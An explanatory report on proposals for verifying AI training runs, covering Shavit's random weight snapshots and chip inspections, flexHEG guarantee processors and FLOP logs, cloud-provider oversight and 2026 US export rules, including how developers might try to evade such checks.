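# Technical proposals for on-chip verification of AI training

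## What has to be verified, and what a cloud provider can check

Proposals for on-chip verification of AI training would build evidence-gathering into the processors that companies use to train large AI models. A government or a rival state could use this evidence to check whether a developer followed agreed rules about what it trained and how. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep sparse logs of their own activity, which inspectors later compare with the developer's records. A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts a second, auditable processor next to the AI chip to monitor its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the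 engineering.

Many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which could monitor them and report to a government. This would be simpler than either design, so the case for special hardware depends on whether it can verify things that a cloud provider cannot.

### Training runs and the rules on them

A neural network is a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step until the network performs well on its training data. A large model's weights do not fit in the memory of one AI chip (a specialised data-centre processor such as a GPU or TPU), so engineers split them into shards, one per chip, each holding millions or billions of values. At every step, the chips calculate corrections to the weights, exchange results over fast links and update their shards. This continues for weeks or months. *Governing Through the Cloud*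 (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the clusters used to train the most advanced models at thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and Google's PaLM about 2.56 × 10²⁴. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Shavit calculates that training GPT-3 would take ten H100s a year, while a projected run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 412,000 H100s a year. He assumes that every chip always runs at full speed, so real clusters need more chips.

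Regulators like to measure training compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because chips are physical objects that few firms make and an inspector can count. But compute is still a proxy, and Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably use it to predict which abilities a model will have, and that small models, which can also do harm, fall outside any scheme of this kind.

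Counting chips does not settle much on its own, either. The same machines can train a useful model or a criminal one, and only the code and data differ. Shavit compares them to the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. He wants a verifier to be able to establish several things about a run:

- the total training compute
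- properties of the training data, such as whether a language model's text included code for exploiting security holes
- the hyperparameters, meaning the settings the developer chose, such as the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards)
- the model's performance on agreed benchmarks, including after further training on a particular task

Rules could combine these criteria. For example, a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code might have to stay below a certain score on a hacking test. Governments could then require developers to report large training runs, seek approval for them, or give the resulting models safety training.

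Negative claims are the hardest to support. A developer that wants to show it has trained nothing above a threshold has to explain what all its chips were doing, because one compliant run doesn't rule out a forbidden one. In what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, the developer documents every workload and shows that none contributed to a forbidden run and that their total matches the capacity of its data centres.

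Shavit calls the chips' owner the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier. In domestic regulation these are a company and its regulator, while in an international agreement they may be two rival states, or a state and an international inspectorate. He assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

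The designs use some standard security tools. Firmware is low-level code that runs on a device, and a chip can be designed to run only versions signed by an approved party. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file that does not reveal the file's contents. In practice, no other file will produce the same hash, so a developer that hands over a hash cannot later swap the file unnoticed. Attestation is a statement about which device and software are running, signed with a key inside the hardware.

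### Oversight through the cloud

Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud companies a role like that of airlines, which check passengers' identities, or banks, which keep records to help stop money laundering. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, end their access. They already know who pays and how heavily each customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use this information to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer users) and to work out how much compute a job consumed.

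That covers the first item on Shavit's list, but a provider is poorly placed to check the rest. Heim and colleagues say that it cannot verify the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Requiring that access by law would be contentious in the United States, where Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, finds significant constitutional concerns with monitoring schemes that require access to encrypted user data. Heim and colleagues hope instead for confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's data from the provider while attesting to the code that runs on it. The cloud option would then rely on much of the same technology as the hardware option.

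American rules in late 2026 require less than Heim and colleagues proposed. Their proposal was modelled on Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and export controls have since replaced part of it. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, changed the terms on which it reviews applications to export certain chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe the recipient's procedures for screening remote users and list intended cloud customers in China and certain other countries. In June, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security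 Act. The bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Under a stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. About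 750 H100s would reach it. Running at full speed for a year, they could perform some 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the amount used to train PaLM.

These tests depend mainly on who the customer is and how much compute it gets, and a provider can apply them without knowing much about the model. They also rely on the provider being honest. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

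### What the hardware is supposed to add

Rival states may have no intermediary that they both trust. Petrie and colleagues say that the ideal would be a third party that inspects everything and passes on only its findings, but that finding or creating one acceptable to all major powers is extremely difficult. Beijing is very unlikely to trust an American cloud company's reports on American developers, as is Washington to trust a Chinese company's reports on Chinese developers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs multilateral adoption, since developers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules, but they leave the international side largely unexplored.

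Petrie and Aarne do not extend this argument to domestic regulation, where they accept that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how developers use their chips. Even with on-chip verification, each state would still have to trust that the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever signs its firmware had left no back door, which is why the flexHEG proposal calls for open-source designs and a monitored supply chain. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that if the main states trusted each other enough, less sophisticated methods might make flexHEG unnecessary.

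A second difficulty for the cloud approach is that some developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues count these firms as compute providers too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. This closes the legal loophole but doesn't improve the evidence, because the company under scrutiny still keeps the records, and Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may be unreliable.

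In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer with its own data centre declares that 80% of its compute goes to inference and 20% to training, when the entire facility is training one model. Suppose, for illustration, that the facility has 20,000 H100s running at full speed for 90 days, and that the law sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model. The declared training comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the limit, but the real run comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds it.

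If the developer were renting those chips, the provider might well notice. Petrie and Aarne say it could do so where the chips must be tightly networked, either by monitoring the connections between machines or through hardware-backed network reports. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, while inference needs far less communication between chips, so heavy traffic between the "inference" and "training" machines would be suspicious. This evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts for it to learn from, which resembles inference.

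The provider would have much more trouble with a run that the developer had split over time. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could present successive stages of one large training run as unrelated runs. Ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, add up to 10²⁷ FLOP. The network traffic of each run need not look suspicious. The runs are linked by a file of weights, which a provider that cannot read its customer's data has no easy way to recognise. The provider could count all of a customer's training in a year as one run, but that would also catch honest developers with many projects, and a customer could evade it by opening an account with another provider. FlexHEG would address this by attaching a running count of FLOP to the data that passes between devices.

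Providers can also miss a run that is spread over several of them, since each sees only its own share. A government that received reports from all of them could add up the shares, but it might not get reports from providers beyond its reach. The November rule already counts data centres together if they operate as a linked whole. Shavit's scheme faces a similar problem, because several chip owners might each lend a small part of their stock to a shared run, which makes the run harder to catch by auditing any one of them. He proposes that an international verifier monitor all owners as if they were one, which takes many more inspections.

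The privacy gain over cloud checks seems to depend on the rule. In flexHEG, devices would issue signed receipts for the work they contributed to a model, and the guarantee processors would combine these into a single statement, such as that the model took less than a given number of FLOP. The verifier would not see the model or the exact total. For this rule the gain looks modest, because Heim and colleagues think providers can estimate compute from non-confidential information they largely already have. The gain is larger for rules on data or training methods, where a provider would have to inspect the customer's work, but these rules are also harder to automate. Where a device cannot do the check alone, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative might read the detailed receipts in a controlled setting, which would sacrifice some privacy.

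FlexHEG could also let an owner commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to back out early, and prove to others that it had done so. Shavit's logs can only be used to detect violations after they have happened. Cloud providers have some control over future use because they can cut a customer off. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, note that a government controls where exported chips first go but has no direct control over who gets them next, whereas a cloud provider can restrict access by geography or jurisdiction. This does little to reassure a rival state, since the provider and its government can change their minds, and a state that runs its own data centres has no provider that could cut it off.

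These proposals are only loosely "on-chip". Shavit's plan also needs inspectors to physically examine a sample of chips, and chip-producing countries to track who owns them. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEG devices to need occasional inspections too, and therefore a register of owners and locations. FlexHEG's guarantee processor does not have to be on the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think one promising option is to build it into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because a third party could make the card and much of the traffic between machines already passes through it. Shavit's plan requires less of the hardware than flexHEG does, mainly firmware that occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in a chip's memory.

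## Logging a training run and inspecting a sample of chips

The fingerprint comes from the shard of weights that a chip holds during training. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the shard to storage that the prover controls. He calls this copy a weight snapshot. The firmware also hashes the snapshot and either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else on the chip can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip waits for the server's confirmation before it resumes work.

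Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because a prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. A verifier can learn little from one shard, since the rest of the model is missing. But the shard's values are determined almost entirely by the run's settings, its random seed and the order of its data. Shavit thinks it plausible that a prover would struggle to find a second, legitimate-looking run that ends in the same values. The verifier can therefore require the prover to explain how each snapshot was produced.

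The training transcript is the prover's account of a training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and periodic copies of the full set of weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint can take up terabytes. The prover needs a transcript for every run on an inspected chip, however small, because a shard of the weights alone doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one.

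From time to time the prover reports the hashes its chips have logged, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. The verifier then picks chips at random from an ownership register and inspects them in the data centre or at a neutral site. An inspector checks the serial number to confirm that the prover still has the chip, compares the stored hashes with the reported ones, and looks for signs of tampering.

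### The register

A prover with secret chips could train on those and show inspectors the others, so the verifier needs to know who owns every chip. Shavit considers this feasible because few factories can make AI chips. An international body would monitor the production lines and track the chips through packaging to their first owner. Owners would report resales and losses, and whoever last held a missing chip would be held responsible for it. The random inspections would test whether the ownership records were accurate.

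The industry is still concentrated enough for this scheme. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Smuggling is a bigger worry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. If someone could link all these chips and run them at full speed, the chips would take about nine days to match the compute used in the largest known training run. A register would show that the chips had gone missing, but not what they had been used to train.

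### How many chips to inspect

Shavit wants the verifier to have a probability p of finding at least one incriminating snapshot within Tₘ days of the end of a forbidden run. In every period of Tₘ days, the verifier has to inspect s chips, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

and

- H is the number of FLOP above which a run counts as large
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
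- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the prover owns
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs in a day

A prover needs at least H/(aT) chips to perform H FLOP in T days, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is H/(aTC). The chance that this chip logged at least one snapshot in Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying the two gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of inspections that reduces the chance that they all miss to 1 − p. The last factor, Tₘ/T, spreads these inspections over the monitoring periods of a long run.

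Shavit estimates how many chips a verifier would have to inspect for a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the world had ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He assumes that the run lasts 30 days, that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and that the verifier samples chips every 30 days. The run would use about 1,273 chips, or one in every 7,900, and about 95% of them would have logged a snapshot. The verifier would have to inspect about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 in 2021.

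A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run is not evidence of a violation, because the prover could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP, which leave at least another H FLOP in which any snapshot counts as evidence. A verifier that wants to catch runs of size H has to use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

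Using fewer chips for longer barely lowers the prover's chance of being caught. Each inspection is less likely to hit one of the chips used, but the run goes through more rounds of inspection, and the two effects almost cancel out. Suppose a run would occupy a fifth of the prover's chips for a month, and the verifier has a 90% chance of catching it. If the prover stretches the run to a hundred months, Shavit's formula still gives a chance of about 87%. He finds a reduction of less than 5% in every case he examines. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, since the run produces as many snapshots as before but spreads them over more chips.

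### The same sum in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million chips had shipped by late 2025, so the average chip is about three-quarters as fast as an H100. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With these figures and Shavit's other assumptions, the run would take about 257,000 chips, or 1.3% of the world's stock. The verifier would need about 190 inspections a month, or 2,300 a year, which two or three inspectors could do.

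This is too optimistic, for three reasons. The guarantee starts at 2H, so catching Grok 4 itself takes twice as many inspections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that leading developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers. Chips process these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in Shavit's calculation. The stock has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been increasing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has kept pace, it is now about 2.5 times the late-2025 figure. Together, these corrections multiply the number of inspections by about ten.

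| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, late-2025 stock | Inspections a year, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 11,400 | 115,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 115,000 | 1,150,000 |

Even with the corrected figure, a run the size of Grok 4's would need only 23 inspectors. Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would need more than a thousand, and such runs are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

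The true record for training compute may be higher than Grok 4's. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges AI companies to start publishing how much compute they use for each model. Without such figures, Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Snapshots could disrupt very large runs. The chips in a training run work in step, so freezing one may hold up the rest. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 257,000 chips would be interrupted about every three seconds. A verifier could take far fewer snapshots and inspect more chips instead. With one snapshot per chip every hundred days, the uncorrected figure for Grok 4 rises from 2,300 inspections a year to about 8,400.

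### Checking that a transcript is genuine

Once an inspector has a hash, the verifier must check whether the prover's transcript describes the run that produced it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. It also wouldn't give identical weights, because small variations in how the hardware calculates make two copies of the same run diverge.

Shavit starts from proof of learning, a method that Jia and others proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The owner saves a transcript during training. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. If each repetition ends within a tolerance, ε, of the recorded checkpoint, the verifier accepts the claim. The tolerance allows for the hardware's noise over that number of steps. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023)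 suggests using the same method to check that a developer trained a model only on data from a public trust, but warns that companies may hesitate to reveal their transcripts.

Shavit proposes getting around that reluctance with a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both the prover and the verifier trust. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The verifier chooses which segments to test and supplies the hashes, while the prover supplies the data, settings and weights. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, reruns each segment and compares the relevant part of the result with the snapshot. The prover must have kept the snapshot as well as its hash, because hashes can only show an exact match. The verifier sees only a pass or a fail. The same cluster can then check whether the rules were followed, for instance by examining a random sample of the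 training data or running the finished model on agreed benchmarks.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle replace the cluster. Shavit rejects this option because such proofs can't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. But the cluster may need a separate version for each type of AI chip, and rival states would have to agree on who guards it.

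Other researchers soon found ways to fool the early proof-of-learning schemes, and Shavit needs something harder to achieve, which he calls proof of training transcript. Proof of learning guards against an outsider who has the finished model but not its history, while Shavit's scheme must guard against the developer, who knows exactly how the run went and can alter the true transcript where it breaks the rules. A state might also spend more compute on a forgery than on the run itself. His definition measures a protocol's quality by two times, J and F. Checking should take no longer than J, and no method should be able to produce a convincing forgery, meaning a transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the real ones, in less than F. He offers no protocol that provably meets this definition and leaves finding one to later research.

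He suggests ways to make forgery harder. One is to require every run to start from random weights, generated by a known procedure from a short seed that the verifier can check later. The prover then can't pass off a snapshot as the random starting point of a run that had barely begun, or present one long run as several short ones, the trick that a cloud provider would struggle to detect. The rule raises a question about models built on someone else's published weights, since the developer may have no transcript for the earlier training.

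Another defense is precommitment. Before training starts, the chip's firmware logs a hash of the settings and the ordered training data. The prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't design false data that would lead to matching weights. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it.

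*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turns some of this into working tests. It describes a way for a developer to commit verifiably to a random seed. It also uses the fact that models temporarily overfit, doing unusually well on examples they have just trained on. If the data in a transcript are real, the checkpoints should show this effect. In experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including every one then known from research on proof of learning. However, a prover could design a new forgery with these tests in mind.

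*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists tests for code and data designed to fool partial repetition among the main research challenges, along with building small trusted clusters. It also describes a version that needs no logging on the chip. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and a secure cluster would repeat parts of the declared work to check that this work accounted for the total. This could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get round both the on-chip and the sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible even at short notice, given enough political will and some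 cooperation from the countries under scrutiny.

### How well this fits current training

The scheme is useful only if dangerous models need large runs on data-centre chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which supports this premise. But greater size doesn't always bring greater capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks the total including experiments was probably higher.

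More recently, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The pseudonymous writer regards this as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Inspectors could still cope with runs of this size, since the corrected figure in the table comes to about 115 such runs, but they are much easier to hide. About 4,200 H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months.

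That makes unmonitored chips a serious gap. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. His scheme can't guarantee to detect a training run small enough for these chips to handle together. The size of run that could go undetected should shrink as the chips age, but slowly. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

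Shavit also has to exempt some chips, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling and he knows of no straightforward way to tell training from other computing. Until someone finds one, the guarantee applies only to the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. Exemptions would have to be very small, because a month-long run the size of Grok 4's would take 1.3% of the late-2025 stock.

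Spreading a run over several data centres is only a limited problem for the verifier, because it draws chips from a register and doesn't need to know which ones are working together. Developers may have more reason to spread runs in future, as Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027, after which companies might add more clusters. The greater danger is methods that let developers train on chips outside the register, such as gaming cards. Large-scale training on these cards is slow and expensive because they exchange data at much lower speeds, 64 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's RTX 4090 against 900 for an H100. If slow connections became less of a handicap, Shavit suggests, governments could look for the data centres themselves or regulate the high-capacity switches that connect the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About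 AI Development* lists advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

Developers must also be able to reproduce their training closely. They would have to record every source of randomness and rerun the segment on similar hardware. Shavit calls even this a nontrivial technical challenge, particularly where several models train together. He thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and the overhead depends on how much training the verifier has to repeat.

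Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to verify this way. A developer training on a fixed collection of text can commit to the data in advance, but in online reinforcement learning the data are the model's own attempts at tasks, which don't exist until training is under way. Shavit says it is not obvious how to extend precommitment to this case. A developer could still commit to the tasks, the code and the random seeds. The verifier would then have to regenerate the model's attempts on the trusted cluster, where a slight numerical difference could change one word and then the rest of the attempt. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling this variation when a model is running, but a verifier would also need to reproduce the responses of anything the model interacted with, such as a website or another program.

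The scheme does not limit what happens to a model after training. Shavit notes that if a forbidden run succeeds, its owner can copy the weights undetected and run the model on consumer hardware. Further training to adapt an existing model for harmful purposes may also be too small for the scheme to detect.

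## Checking the workload inside the device

Shavit's scheme checks a training run afterward by repeating parts of it. FlexHEG would do the check inside the device during the run, and the verifier would receive only a signed claim from the guarantee processor.

The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of that chip's 192 processing units. A simple processor is also easier to trust, because its designers can publish the design without revealing trade secrets, and a rival state can compare it with scans of randomly chosen devices. States that want more assurance could fit three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result.

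### What the guarantee processor can see

Petrie and Aarne list several sources of evidence about a workload:

- the AI chip's memory, which holds the weights and shows how the model is built
- the instructions that the chip receives
- network traffic, which shows how chips divide up a job
- the chip's own counters of operations and memory use
- power consumption, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware

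A cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently. But some are only as reliable as the AI chip itself, whose design is usually secret. For example, a list of instructions is good evidence only if the chip carries them out as given.

The interlock is meant to remove much of this dependence. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it, so the guarantee processor can check the chip's outputs against its inputs without looking inside it. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. This lets the guarantee processors identify which chips are working together, which is necessary because a single chip in a large run seems only to be multiplying matrices, whatever the model.

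What the interlock can monitor depends on where it is placed. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which handles only the traffic that leaves a group of chips. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. The card could read the chips' memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings. An interlock between a chip and its memory could monitor more, but it would have to process about 3,000 gigabytes a second on an H100, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network.

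### Four ways to check a workload

| Method | Privacy | Accuracy | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs for auditors | Low, since auditors see how the developer works | Good, if auditors spot subtle disguises | Skilled engineers' time |
| Automatic classification of unmodified workloads | High | Errors in both directions | Almost none, until a false alarm |
| Declared compute graph | High | Potentially very good, but needs much more research | Software must declare every operation |
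| Restricted programming framework | High | Good for the rules built into it | Developers must adapt their code and give up some techniques |

The logs could include snapshots like Shavit's, along with the instructions each chip ran. To reduce the exposure of trade secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers keep the logs and release them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or after a delay that makes the contents less sensitive.

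Automatic classification has made the most visible progress. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training, inference and other computing with 98.2% accuracy. It uses only readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and utilisation, and can recognise training on types of chip it was not trained on. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) attempts the same task using only the signal that leaks from the power supply. Its classifier first determines whether a job involves AI, then whether it is training or inference.

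Both papers also test deliberately disguised workloads, where classification is weakest. A prover with a copy of the classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would help against a covert adversary. So would running improved versions over old logs, because the prover could never be sure that a past violation would stay hidden. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep such a secret from a state, and some agreements will depend on open methods. An honest developer may also face a false alarm that it can't clear up without revealing its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could reproduce the error with a harmless workload instead.

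Classification also gives limited detail. A power reading may show that a chip is training a model, but not which data it is using or how much compute has already been used to train the weights. To determine this, the guarantee processor needs a compute graph, which records each operation and the data it used and produced.

The developer's software could declare the whole graph in advance or declare each operation as it happens. Declaring the graph in advance doesn't work for many current models, such as "mixture of experts" models, in which the input determines which parts of the network run. Declaring each operation as it happens avoids this problem, since the record only has to cover what the chip did.

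The guarantee processor checks the declarations by recomputing randomly chosen parts of the results. Suppose it can recheck one operation in 192, and the prover can't predict which. A prover that misdescribes 1,000 operations then has about a 0.5% chance, (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, of going undetected.

Storing the graph is harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip might run ten operations a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, or 10 KB a second. One chip's record of a 90-day run would be a manageable 78 GB, but a claim about the model depends on every chip that contributed. With 100,000 chips, the full graph grows by 1 GB a second and reaches 7.8 million GB in 90 days, far too much for each device to store. With a million chips, it would grow faster than a solid-state drive can write. The devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves and keep summaries, perhaps one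 for each checkpoint.

A restricted framework avoids much of this work by giving developers only a limited set of commands for using the chip. It could leave out the commands that a forbidden workload needs, or require developers to enter their model's size before running it. Petrie and Aarne still prefer compute graphs declared during the run, because they are more flexible than a framework and harder to fool than a classifier. They would focus the most ambitious research on these graphs and use other methods in the meantime.

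### Counting FLOP across many chips

For a limit on training compute, the devices don't need the full graph. Each interlock can keep a short log of the chips that contributed to its data, with a FLOP count for each. Petrie and Aarne describe the procedure:

1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
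2. As the chip works, the interlock raises that count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the total compute used to produce the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With separate entries, the incoming log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

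Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips comes to about 30 MB. This is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large run send one another. A chip may still be working while it sends its output, so the interlock adds an allowance to the count and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

The total includes all work that could have influenced the data, even if it did not. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, and the text comes with its log, the small model's total includes the large one's. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit should cover that earlier work. But the log can miss work that a chip discards, such as failed attempts to write out reasoning for a model to learn from. In reinforcement learning, this could be a substantial share of the compute.

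Data from outside the system arrives without a log, and it could contain the results of an earlier run. To address this, the interlock can log the hash of incoming data. An auditor then samples the data and signs the same hash if people produced it. Alternatively, the interlock can impose a delay by accepting only data whose hash an auditor saw, or a public blockchain recorded, some months before. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP per run and the delay is three months, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP through successive runs. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from secretly training one model in parallel, because they would have to exchange results constantly.

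Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without either check, as long as the interlock counts them. Reinforcement learning might depend on this exception, since training a model to use a website would be impractical if each page took three months to arrive.

Petrie and colleagues also point out that a developer could get around the limit by training several models, each within it, and combining them into a larger system that no device ever checks as a whole. They expect such a system to work less well than a single large model, so a verifier could compensate by setting the limit lower.

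### Showing that no forbidden run took place

Compute accounting would rely on the devices' signed records. The total computing capacity not accounted for in those records would have to be too small for a forbidden training run.

The margin for error can be narrow. In a year, 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner must account for 97% of that capacity. A classifier that misjudged 1.8% of the compute would leave 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in doubt, more than half the limit, even if no one tried to fool it. With 180,000 chips, the compute in doubt would itself exceed the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most classification methods make it hard to account for enough of the compute.

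Chips also spend much of their time idle or below full speed, and a hidden run could use that spare capacity. A guarantee processor could certify that its chip was idle. Without one, the verifier has to estimate how efficiently each declared workload should have run, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

Compute accounting could also help with the scientific users that Shavit had to exempt. The owner of a climate-modelling cluster could combine its records into a single statement that the chips had run no AI workloads that month.

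### From verification to enforcement

With verification alone, an owner can still break the rules and face the consequences. FlexHEG could also be set to enforce the rules. The guarantee processor might stop a training run that reached its FLOP limit, or block further training until the model passed a test.

Enforcement requires some control over the device after it is sold. A remote "stop" signal is unreliable because the owner can block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only dependable off switch is a licence that expires. The device keeps time with its own secure clock and stops working unless it receives a new licence, which can arrive by any route, including offline. Each licence can specify the oldest firmware version allowed, so that owners can't avoid new rules by keeping old firmware. If licences last three months, an owner can delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter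 licences shorten this delay but are more work for the operator.

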